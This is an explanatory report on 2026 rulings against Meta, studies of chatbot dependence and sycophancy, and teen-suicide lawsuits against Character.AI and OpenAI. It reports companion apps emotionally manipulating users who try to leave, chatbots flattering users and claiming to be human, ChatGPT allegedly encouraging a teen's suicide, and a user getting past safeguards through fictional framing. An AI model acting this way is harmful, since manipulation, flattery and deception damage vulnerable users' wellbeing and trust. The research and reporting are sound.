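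This objection is much stronger for some duties than for others. Meta must reduce teenagers' exposure to "age inappropriate content", and somebody has to decide which posts that covers. Some of those posts will be lawful, and a few may be useful to a teenager who can't ask her parents. Hiding like counts or muting notifications during school requires no judgement about what a post says. The time limit falls in between, because it applies to every post equally but stops a teenager from reading and posting for the rest of the day.

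A settlement is also less durable than a law. AEI, a think tank that favours free markets, calls the settlement "a 10-year experiment", and the Knight-Georgetown Institute contrasts it with legislation that could have a more permanent effect. But the states got an agreement after eight days of trial, and Congress has passed nothing comparable.

### New Mexico's verdict and court order

New Mexico wasn't part of the settlement because it had already taken Meta to trial. In March 2026 a jury in Santa Fe imposed $375 million in civil penalties. According to Education Week (2026), the jurors found that Meta had knowingly damaged children's mental health and had hidden what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its services. The verdict came a day before Kaley's in Los Angeles, but it concerned Meta's conduct towards the public rather than one person's illness.

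A second phase, held in May without a jury, dealt with public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a community's health or safety. The usual remedy is to make whoever caused the nuisance pay to clean it up. Judge Bryan Biedscheid compared the platforms to factories and the psychological harm to their pollution (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*). He faulted endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and content recommendations (Volack and Zahn, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court*).

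The judge concluded that the state has a teenage mental health crisis and that Meta's platforms are "a significant contributing cause" of it, as quoted by Tech Policy Press. That finding goes further than the verdict in Kaley's case or what the published research can establish. Like her jury, the judge only had to find the claim more likely than not, so his conclusion doesn't settle the scientific question.

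A New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund over five years, of which $420 million, or 74%, is for treating young people (Ortutay and Yu, 2026). Together with the March penalty, this brings Meta's liability in the case to $942 million. The court also ordered changes for the same five years, including monthly limits on teenagers' use, restrictions on notifications, tighter controls on adults who contact minors, better review of reports of child sexual abuse, and safeguards for AI chatbots (Fox Business, *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M*). Meta said it would appeal.

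The state had asked for more than it got. KVIA's *$375 Million landmark verdict against Meta; judge rejects request to postpone trial* (2026) describes the state's proposals before the second phase, including a limit of 90 hours a month. That averages three hours a day, looser than the two hours in the settlement. A monthly limit also lets a teenager spend eight hours on Instagram on a Saturday and use it less later in the month, so it would do little to protect sleep on any particular night.

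Biedscheid refused the state's request to make Meta redesign its recommendation algorithms, according to PPC Land. The settlement doesn't require a redesign either. Meta must limit how long teenagers use the apps and let them opt out of personalisation, but it can still predict which posts will keep users of the standard feed watching.

Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, publicly welcomed the settlement as "a testament to the attorneys general across the country", but Fortune (2026) reports that he considers it weaker than what his own state won. He has a good case on chatbots, which New Mexico's order covers explicitly, and on accountability, since Meta lost at trial there and admitted nothing in the settlement. His case is weaker on the time limit if the judge's monthly figure is close to the one the state requested. KANW (2026) reports that Torrez praised the August ruling in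 New Mexico's case but complained that decades-old laws still limit what his office can do to protect children online.

New Mexico has since won a much larger judgment against Meta, for $25 billion, in a separate case about data privacy. That case grew out of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data on millions of Facebook users, so the judgment is not evidence about whether Instagram harms teenagers.

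### What the judgments mean for Meta's chatbots

The settlement applies to Instagram and Facebook and provides for new platforms that Meta may launch, but its definition of a new platform excludes products whose primary function is AI features or chatbots. The duties would presumably apply to a new Meta app for sharing photos with friends, but they would not apply to one in which teenagers talk to an AI companion. The same reasoning suggests that Meta AI's separate app is outside the settlement, so a teenager who has used up her two hours on Instagram could still chat there all night.

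Chatbots inside Instagram are harder to classify. Instagram is clearly covered, and adding a chatbot doesn't change its primary function. But teenagers talk to Meta AI much as they message a friend, and direct messaging is exempt from the time limit and the night-time block. Meta's stated reason for the exemption, keeping teenagers in touch with friends and family, doesn't apply to a chatbot. If Meta treats these conversations as messages anyway, a 14-year-old could be blocked from seeing her friends' photos at midnight but still be able to talk to Meta AI. The auditor and the states may have to settle this before the block takes effect.

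"Primary function" is also a vague test. A new app might show AI-made videos alongside posts from friends, or put AI characters into group chats with real classmates. Meta could argue that the app's main function was AI, and the states that it was social networking. Comparing the time users spend on each function would be one way to decide, but the answer might change from month to month.

New Mexico's order covers chatbots, but it's unclear whether that includes AI characters. Fox Business mentions "safeguards for AI chatbots" without distinguishing characters from Meta's general assistant. It would be odd to leave characters out, since they are chatbots by any ordinary definition and are more likely than an assistant to lead to emotional dependence. A separate question is whether Meta has to block them for teenagers or only restrict what they write.

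The states are still concerned about chatbots despite the exclusion. On the day of the settlement, Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, who helped lead the case, said "AI chatbots pose a comparable concern". Whitford and Miller (2026), in *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*, expect chatbot companies to face more pressure from the states as a result. The Illinois Attorney General's Office noted in its own announcement that a coalition of attorneys general had called on the industry in 2025 to address sycophantic and delusional replies from chatbots. A time limit doesn't address sycophancy, because a chatbot can give a teenager dangerous encouragement in the first five minutes.

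Some of the duties would suit chatbots better than others. Muting notifications at night would be easy and would barely inconvenience users, and an auditor could check a chatbot's age assurance just as well as Instagram's. Hidden like counts have no equivalent in a private conversation. A two-hour limit would affect few teenagers, because those who used AI on a given day spent about an hour on it, and some of those affected would be doing homework. A limit on one kind of conversation, such as role-play with a companion, would be better targeted, but the company would have to classify teenagers' conversations.

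### Whether limits, pauses and defaults work

Nobody can measure the settlement's effect yet, because its first deadlines fall in late December. The closest evidence is from tests of similar tools, and the results depend heavily on how easily a person can keep using the app.

TikTok's default time limit for teenagers had little effect on their use of the app. The limit, introduced in 2023, was 60 minutes a day, but teenagers could override it themselves by entering a passcode. According to internal documents that became public in 2024 through a lawsuit by Kentucky, it cut average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, a fall of just over 1%.

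Limits that people choose for themselves work better. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Lena Song, 2022) reports an experiment that gave randomly chosen American adults an app for setting daily limits on their phone use. Their use of social media and other tempting apps fell by about 16% over the following weeks. The paper treats this as evidence of a self-control problem, since people content with their use would have had no reason to set a limit. But these adults wanted to cut back, and many 14-year-olds on Instagram don't. Meta's limit is stricter in one way, because teenagers need a parent's permission to lift it.

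Pauses can also work for people who want them. *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec* (Grüning and colleagues, 2023) studied 280 people who had installed software that makes them wait briefly whenever they open a chosen app. They closed the app about 36% of the time. The study had no comparison group, one of the researchers had developed the software, and all the participants had chosen to be interrupted. The pause also came before they started scrolling, when stopping is presumably easiest. Meta's pauses will come after 15 minutes, and most of the teenagers who get them won't have asked for them.

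People tend to keep default settings when changing them takes effort. Meta said in 2025 that 97% of its users aged 13 to 15 had kept the default restrictions of its Teen Accounts, which they need a parent's permission to loosen. That suggests most families will also keep the new time limit. It also suggests that few teenagers will switch to the non-personalised feed, since the personalised feed, which Meta prefers, is the default.

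These figures don't include teenagers who get round a restriction altogether. Leah Plunkett, a Harvard law lecturer interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *Will Meta settlement reduce physical, mental health risks for young users?* (2026), thinks the duty to look for secondary accounts will help, but that a determined teenager could still find a way around the restrictions. A false birthday on a new phone would be enough if age assurance didn't detect it. South Korea's night-time ban on online games for under-16s seems to have had no effect, which is another reason for caution.

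Using an app less also matters only if it improves young users' wellbeing. Trials that reduced social media use found small average improvements in mood, mostly among adults who had agreed to take part. The most relevant study under way is the IRL Trial in Bradford, because it tests limits on teenagers similar to those in the settlement's second phase. Its limits cover social media as a whole rather than each app separately, so it is harder for teenagers to switch to a rival app than under Meta's settlement. If the trial's limits don't reduce anxiety, the settlement's weaker ones are unlikely to.

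Because the settlement's changes apply only in participating states, researchers could study whether they help by comparing sleep records and surveys of teenagers in Georgia and Florida before and after February 2027. Braghieri and colleagues made a similar comparison between colleges that got Facebook at different times. Florida differs from its neighbours in other ways, and Meta might make the same changes everywhere. If it doesn't, the comparison would show more about the limits' effects than an auditor's confirmation that Meta had switched them on.

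## What studies of chatbot users have found about dependence and loneliness

The 2026 judgments against Meta mostly don't cover chatbots, and the evidence about how chatbots affect their users is newer and more limited than the evidence about Instagram. Several randomised trials suggest that a chatbot's manner can make people more attached to it, and that the heaviest users tend to be lonelier and more dependent. The trials don't show that heavy use causes this loneliness or dependence, and nearly all participants were adults.

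### The four-week ChatGPT trial

The best-known trial was a joint project of the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a businesslike voice or a more expressive voice, and to have one of three kinds of conversation. Some people got a personal prompt each day, such as what they were most grateful for, others got an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped modern technology, and the rest could talk about anything. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and "problematic use", which is close to what other researchers call compulsive use.

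Participants chose how long to talk beyond the five-minute minimum. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, but individual averages ranged from 1 minute to almost 28.

By the end of the trial, participants were slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. Neither change is strong evidence of ChatGPT's effects, because the trial had no comparison group that went without a chatbot. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the time of year could have caused both.

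Voice users were a little less lonely and less dependent at the end than text users who spent the same amount of time. The difference in loneliness was at most 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4, or about 0.05 SD, and it faded among people who talked for longer. The comparison is less clean than random assignment suggests, because participants chose how long to talk. Those with the expressive voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 for text users, and the researchers adjusted for that difference. The adjustment would hide any harm an expressive voice does by keeping people talking.

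People given personal prompts ended the study slightly lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot than those who could talk about whatever they liked. Among heavy users, discussing impersonal topics was associated with more dependence. Fang and colleagues suggest that some people may come to rely on a chatbot for decisions and problem-solving rather than comfort, but they did not set out to test this.

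The most consistent finding was that people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier at the end of the study, saw other people less, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. The link was strongest for dependence, with a regression coefficient of 0.10, compared with 0.03 for loneliness.

### Why the link with heavy use is only a correlation

Participants chose how long to talk, so whatever made some of them talk for longer could also have made them lonelier. Suppose a woman's relationship ends in the second week. She spends her evenings talking to ChatGPT, and by the fourth week she is lonelier than when she started. Her data would look the same if ChatGPT had made her lonelier. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that doesn't account for a break-up during the study.

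A trial could settle this by randomly assigning how long participants talk to a chatbot each day, for example five minutes for half of them and thirty for the other half.

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) give more detail on the same trial in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. When they sorted participants into tenths by total time spent using the chatbot, the decreases in socialising and increases in dependence were statistically significant only in the highest groups. Of the 2,539 people who signed up, 981 finished. If people who disliked talking to a chatbot were more likely to drop out, those who remained would be unusually prone to attachment.

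The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* reports that OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment before, and that the results surprised the researchers. According to the article, voice made no difference and the people who used ChatGPT most did worst. This simplifies the findings on voice, but only slightly, because the differences were very small.

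### Emotional use of ChatGPT outside the trial

Phang and colleagues also used software to search more than 3 million real ChatGPT conversations for emotional cues, such as users seeking support or expressing affection. No human read the conversations. The researchers focused on about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, each of whom had been among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day.

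Even among these people, emotional use was rare. For most of the cues, most users showed them in fewer than 1% of their conversations, or never. Among the top tenth of users, the cues appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of conversations. Over three months, emotional use stayed level or fell for most users but rose for a small group. The researchers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or events in these users' lives had caused the rise.

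A survey of 4,076 users, including a random sample of people who used voice mode, found that only a minority considered ChatGPT a friend. Heavy users were slightly more likely to say so.

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of all ChatGPT users show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in a given week. It also estimates that 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These groups overlap. ChatGPT had over 400 million weekly users early that year, according to Phang and colleagues, and 0.15% of 400 million is 600,000 people.

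Small detection errors can distort these estimates because the behaviour is so rare. If 1,000 of a million users were strongly attached to ChatGPT, and the software found all of them but was wrong about one in 2,000 of the others, it would flag about 1,500 people, or 0.15%, and a third of them would be false alarms. It would also miss anyone who is attached but doesn't say so. OpenAI acknowledges the false alarms and the difficulty of detection, and warns that its figures may change materially.

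The estimates also describe people's state when they use ChatGPT and don't show whether ChatGPT caused it. Some people would have been suicidal anyway. OpenAI gave no breakdown by age, so we can't say whether the rate among teenagers is higher or lower than 0.15%.

### Companion apps that resist goodbyes

Many people say goodbye to a chatbot before closing it, which gives the app a chance to persuade them to stay. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six popular companion apps respond to these goodbyes. They ran 200 conversations per app, in which another AI model played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then said it was leaving.

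| App | Goodbyes that met with emotional manipulation |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average is 37.4% for the first five apps, or 31% when Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, is included. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other companions said they would suffer if abandoned, hinted that the user would miss out on something, or wrote as if they were physically holding the user back.

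De Freitas and colleagues think the apps' business models encourage this, since most of the apps earn more when people stay. That is plausible, but the test can't show that anyone designed the replies for that purpose. On several of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters. A character written as a jealous boyfriend will probably object to a goodbye without any instruction to keep users online, though the reason makes little difference to a 14-year-old trying to go to bed.

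To test the tactics, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. When the companion replied with a polite farewell, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. When it said it wanted to tell them one more thing, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6. The paper's headline figure of "up to 14×" more engagement is high mainly because people who got a polite farewell hardly stayed. An extra 82 seconds in one evening is a small effect, but a companion could use the tactic every night.

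People kept chatting after the teaser because they were curious, and some replied to the other tactics because they were angry. Enjoyment wasn't why they stayed. In three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the person said again that they wanted to leave. Many did so politely, even when the companion had just role-played grabbing them by the arm.

In a further experiment, the tactics made people feel manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app. So a company that wants to keep customers for years has some reason to avoid at least the needy and coercive tactics. The teaser is more worrying, because it kept people longest and annoyed few of them.

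### Whether companions relieve loneliness

De Freitas and colleagues have also produced some of the best-known evidence in favour of companions. In earlier work, they found that talking to one can reduce loneliness, largely because users feel heard. In one study, people chatted with a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week.

Longer trials have been less encouraging. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes one in which 183 people either chatted with a companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or on relationships with other people. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion, which counts against the view that companions are inherently addictive.

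The most informative trial varied the chatbot's personality. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the numbers inside a language model to make five versions of it, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

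The warm versions made people more attached. On scales from 0 to 100, their users scored 6 points higher than users of the cold versions for sadness when conversations ended, and 10 points higher for feeling understood. People at first rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but the gap shrank to 4 points by the twentieth conversation. People never found the warm versions more helpful.

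Kirk and colleagues interpret this as "wanting" outlasting "liking", a pattern psychologists also see in addiction. The comparison is suggestive, but the effects were modest. Sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, and mild sadness about a study ending falls far short of dependence. The four weeks of conversations brought no discernible benefit to mental or social health.

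Moderately warm versions produced the most attachment and were the most popular, while the most intensely warm ones put people off. A company that adjusts its chatbot to please users could therefore maximize attachment without intending to.

These results are compatible with the finding that companions reduce loneliness, because a good conversation can cheer someone up for the evening without changing how many friends she has a month later.

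Only one of these studies followed users for as long as a year. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 adults who used Character.AI, and about 12 months later surveyed the 439 they could reach who agreed to take part again. People who had used it intensively at the start were more likely to be using it for companionship a year later, whatever their original reason. Those who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

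Zhang and colleagues take this as support for displacement, but the effect is tiny. People who used chatbots one standard deviation (SD) more intensively spent 0.17 SD less time with others, and people who spent one SD less time with others had about 0.14 SD lower well-being. Multiplying the two gives a difference in well-being of about 0.02 SD.

The researchers also measured time with other people only in the second survey, alongside chatbot use. A man who turned to Character.AI because his friends had moved away during the year would fit the pattern, even though the chatbot had not replaced anyone.

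### Sycophancy and coming back

Sycophancy might keep people using a chatbot, since most of us like being told we're right. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first measured how common it is. They gave 11 AI models requests for personal advice, and the models endorsed what the user had done about 50% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of those cases.

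In the main experiment, 800 adults discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot treated the behaviour of half the participants as justified. Afterwards, those participants were 25% more convinced than the others that they had been right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated themselves 13% more likely to use the chatbot again for similar questions.

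The 13% figure measures people's stated intention to return, and the researchers didn't check whether they did. The researchers had also told the other chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, so some of the 13% may reflect people's dislike of being scolded rather than their liking for flattery.

In one of the studies reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked one to continue with. Participants chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the one-third expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say it had understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it had given the most useful advice.

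People prefer a sycophantic chatbot after a short conversation and say they would return to it, but it is unproven that sycophancy makes them use chatbots more over months. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the appeal of warmth faded by more than half in four weeks, which is a reason for doubt, although warmth and flattery aren't the same.

Training on ratings will still favour sycophancy, because ratings reflect first impressions. Sycophancy can also damage a friendship without heavy use or dependence. A girl who asks a chatbot once whether she should apologise to a friend, and is told she did nothing wrong, may lose that friend.

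### How little of this evidence comes from teenagers

The experiments and the year-long survey above studied adults, most of them well past their teens. *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) reports an experiment that included minors, but its participants never talked to a chatbot.

| Study | Participants' ages | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Adults, average 40 | Used ChatGPT daily for 28 days |
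| Kirk and colleagues | Adults, representative of the UK | Talked to one model on weekdays for four weeks |
| De Freitas and colleagues | Adults, average 42 | Chatted once for 15 minutes |
| Cheng and colleagues | Adults, average 36 | Discussed one conflict in eight rounds |
| Zhang and colleagues | 18 to 90, average 30 | Answered two surveys a year apart |
| Kim and colleagues | 11 to 15, average 13 | Read two short conversations |

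*Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026), a review of the evidence, warns that findings from adults don't automatically apply to adolescents. Teenagers may be more easily drawn in because they are still learning how relationships work and care so much about acceptance. This is a reasonable guess, but among the adults in the trial by Fang and colleagues, older people were slightly more likely to become dependent.

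Kim and colleagues showed 284 young people and their parents two versions of a conversation about being ignored in a school group project. In one, the chatbot wrote that it cared and would always be there. In the other, it gave similar advice but explained that AI doesn't have feelings. Excluding 31 young people who wanted neither or weren't sure, two-thirds preferred the warm version, 14% preferred the plainer one, and the rest liked both equally. Including those 31 lowers the warm version's share to about 60%. Parents liked the warm version less than their children did.

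The young people found the warm chatbot more human and felt closer to it, but didn't rate it significantly more helpful. A company could therefore tone down the affection without making the advice seem worse, at least on a first reading.

Those who preferred the warm version scored about half a standard deviation lower on family relationships and 0.64 standard deviations higher on anxiety than those who preferred the plain one. Reading a 175-word conversation can't have caused these differences, so they show who is attracted to a warm chatbot, but not whether using one would help or harm them.

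### What teenagers report

The main source for teenagers' own accounts of losing control of their chatbot use is *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, a paper from CHI 2026, a conference on how people interact with computers. Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2026) searched a Reddit forum about Character.AI for words such as "addict", "obsess" and "quit", used an AI model to pick out posts by people who gave their age as 13 to 17, and checked the results by hand. That left 318 posts by 291 users.

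Many of the teenagers had started using Character.AI for creative play, or for support when they were struggling and had nobody to turn to. Namvarpour and colleagues compared what happened next with a standard list of six signs of behavioural addiction:

- the activity dominates a person's thoughts (salience)
- she uses it to change her mood
- she needs more of it over time (tolerance)
- she feels bad without it (withdrawal)
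- it causes conflict with other people or other parts of her life
- she goes back to it after trying to stop (relapse)

They found all six. Teenagers also described lost sleep, worse schoolwork and strained relationships. Some had cut down after recognising the harm or getting more involved in life offline, and others had left because changes to the platform annoyed them.

These posts show that some teenagers experience their use of a companion as compulsive, and what that is like, but not how many do. A search for "addict" and "obsess" finds people who feel addicted and misses those who enjoyed Character.AI for a month and then got bored. Finding all six signs is also less surprising because the researchers used that list to sort the posts. And teenagers sometimes say they are addicted to things they just like a lot.

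*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) took a broader approach, sorting Reddit discussions relevant to teenagers into 53 topics, which included emotional support and identity as well as attachment and harm. These discussions too came from people who had chosen to post.

In a survey reported in Scientific American's *How Are AI Chatbots Affecting Teen Development?*, 19% of teenagers who have used AI companions spend at least as much time with them as with their real friends. That is about 14% of all teenagers, but it doesn't show whether the companions replaced the friends.

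UMass Chan Medical School's *Teens are turning to AI chatbots for emotional support* cites research in which 13% to 20% of teenagers had sought support from AI for emotional concerns over two months in 2025. In another study it cites, 63% of the teenagers and young adults who had used a chatbot for mental health advice hadn't told anyone. Some of them may have had nobody they felt able to tell, and the chatbot would then have reached people whom parents and doctors hadn't. But because they hadn't told anyone, nobody else could notice if the advice was bad.

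Teenagers also report benefits in the research that Namvarpour and colleagues review. They like that chatbots are always available, cheap, anonymous and easier to reach than a counsellor with a waiting list. They use them to sort out their feelings without being judged, and some value a listener that doesn't get tired and keeps secrets. Their belief that chatbots keep secrets is partly mistaken, since companies may store conversations and staff may read them. Teenagers also find chatbots useful for rehearsing difficult conversations and getting help with grammar or hard school topics.

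Few studies have tested whether these benefits last. UMass Chan cites Woebot, an automated program based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which reduced symptoms of depression in college students after two weeks. But Woebot was designed for a specific treatment, and most teenagers who want help late at night will open ChatGPT or a similar chatbot.

### Whether the social media patterns reappear

Research on social media found small average effects and a minority with serious problems, and chatbot use looks similar so far. Emotional use of ChatGPT is concentrated in a small group even among its heaviest users, and in the four-week trial the groups that used it most had the worst results. The size of the minority is much less certain. Haidt and Rausch's figure of around 10% for addictive or problematic social media use isn't comparable with OpenAI's 0.15% for heightened attachment, because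 the first comes from questionnaires about people's difficulties and the second from software that scans a week's messages for signs of attachment. Asking the same teenagers the same questions about social media and chatbots would be far more useful.

Time spent was a poor measure for social media, but it may be a better one for chatbots. In the ChatGPT trial, minutes of use per day predicted loneliness and dependence fairly consistently, perhaps partly because the researchers calculated them from usage records rather than people's memories. Zhang and colleagues found that intensity of use, use for companionship and confiding in chatbots were about equally related to time with other people. Time spent still leaves out a lot, since eight rounds of flattery were enough to make people less willing to apologise.

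Causation probably runs both ways here too. The study by Kim and colleagues suggests that anxious young people with worse relationships are drawn to warm chatbots, and the trial by Kirk and colleagues shows that warmth increases attachment. Together they suggest a plausible cycle: a lonely teenager picks a warm companion, grows attached to it and makes less effort with other people. Nobody has shown the whole cycle in the same group of teenagers. Zhang and colleagues came closest with adults, but their main analysis tested only whether chatbot use predicted later well-being, not whether unhappy people went on to use chatbots more.

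## Lawsuits over teenagers' use of Character.AI and ChatGPT

Nearly all the studies of chatbots enrolled adults, but the best-known lawsuits over chatbots concern teenagers who died by suicide. Their families blame Character.AI or ChatGPT, and several state attorneys general have also sued since. None of these cases had reached a verdict by early December 2026, so most of what the public knows about them is allegation. The main ruling so far decided only whether a case could go ahead.

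### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, started using Character.AI in April 2023 and died in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which makes the app, along with its two founders and Google. Both founders had worked at Google before they started the company, and Google rehired them in August 2024.

The *Order* (2025) of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarises Garcia's allegations. Sewell mostly talked to characters from the television series *Game of Thrones*, especially one based on Daenerys Targaryen. Garcia says he became addicted within a couple of months. He wrote in a journal that he couldn't go a day without the character and felt he had fallen in love with it. He spent more time alone in his room and quit his basketball team. Some of his conversations were sexual, and in one the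 Daenerys character asked him to stay faithful to it. According to Wong's *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens*, Garcia also says the company didn't tell her or offer him help when he expressed suicidal thoughts.

In their last exchange, Sewell wrote about coming home to the character, and its reply encouraged him. The reply doesn't mention suicide, and on its own it could pass for ordinary role-play. It is harder to say whether the company should have built software that recognised the danger from his earlier messages.

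Much of the complaint is about design. Characters wrote "Uhm" and "Heh", and dots appeared on the screen as if someone were typing. When users asked, many characters insisted they were real people, and some carried labels such as "Therapist". The app didn't confirm users' ages, and until August 2024 it was rated for ages 12 and over.

### The ruling on speech and products

The companies asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid legal claim. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed.

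The companies' main defence was that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output. Conway accepted that they could invoke their users' right to receive speech, much as a beer seller had once challenged a sales ban on behalf of its young male customers. They still had to show that the output was speech. They compared it to video game dialogue and social media posts, which the First Amendment protects, but Conway said they hadn't explained why the comparison held.

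Conway also drew on a 2024 opinion by Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett. Barrett reasoned that if a company writes a rule to remove posts that express a certain view, the software carries out a choice that people made, but that this may not be true if the company leaves the decision to a language model. Conway concluded that she was "not prepared to hold" that Character.AI's output was speech "at this stage". This left the question open, as the company pointed out to Courthouse News.

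In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman argues that the reasoning is plainly wrong because words strung together are speech by definition, and that the real question is who is speaking. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also criticises the ruling. They have a strong case on the definition, since a reader can learn or take comfort from a paragraph whether or not a person wrote it. Whether chatbot output counts as speech also matters a great deal in practice. Character.AI's motion, as AEI describes it, cited many cases in which courts had dismissed negligence and product liability claims over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led to a minor's suicide.

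Conway's second main question was whether Character.AI is a product. Under strict product liability, a plaintiff has to prove that a defective product caused harm but doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. Courts generally don't treat ideas or words as products. But a Florida court had treated Lyft's app as a product in a case where a man hit by a Lyft driver said the app had distracted the driver. Conway similarly held that Character.AI is a product to the extent that Garcia's claims concern defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

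The lack of age checks is clearly a matter of design, not content. A character's human mannerisms are harder to classify, because the company designs them but they also consist of words. Goldman's objection that design and content can't be separated is therefore stronger here than it was for infinite scroll.

The law doesn't usually hold one person responsible for another's suicide. Garcia argued that the company had a duty to Sewell because it controlled the app, but Judge Conway found no legal authority for that. She let the negligence claim proceed on a broader principle, that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others, and can control it, must take precautions. She also let claims proceed that the company had failed to warn families and had deceived users about whether characters were real. She dismissed Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

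Google remained in the case because Garcia alleged that it contributed technology and computing power to Character.AI. Google says it never had a role in designing or managing Character.AI's model. Goldman worries that this part of the ruling could make any company that supplies a language model liable for what other developers build with it.

Wong reports that in January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in states including Colorado, Texas and New York. Because they settled, no appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling, which doesn't bind other judges.

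### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) calls it the first suit of its kind against OpenAI. The Raines' *Complaint* includes claims for wrongful death, and for defective design and failure to warn under both strict liability and negligence.

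Adam first used ChatGPT for homework. His parents allege that it became his "suicide coach" and isolated him from people who loved him. The Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, advised the family's lawyers. Its *Litigation Case Study* says that ChatGPT brought up suicide six times as often as Adam did, discouraged him from confiding in his family and kept asking follow-up questions. It also says that self-harm flags on Adam's account rose tenfold but ChatGPT didn't disengage. The Raines say OpenAI put continued engagement and session length ahead of his safety. Their lawyer told Fortune (2025) that the trial would be about whether the company had rushed out a dangerous version of ChatGPT to win the AI race.

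OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In a November 2025 filing, it said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). A summary in *Raine v. OpenAI* adds that, by OpenAI's account, he consulted other sources, got around safeguards by pretending to ask for a fictional character, and told ChatGPT that his family had not responded when he reached out. Malik's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* reports that the company's defense also cites "misuse" of ChatGPT and limits to its liability.

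The two sides' counts can both be correct, because ChatGPT could have recommended a helpline 100 times and continued the same conversation each time. The important question is what else ChatGPT said in its replies. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the complaint quoted Adam's chats selectively. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

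The case has not gone to trial. In February 2026 the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) grouped it with 11 other lawsuits against OpenAI and paused them all until a new judge took over. OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it. By 1 December the group had grown to 33 cases, under Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The families still argue that ChatGPT is a product, while OpenAI argues that it is a service. If it is a service, the strict liability claims fail, though negligence claims could survive.

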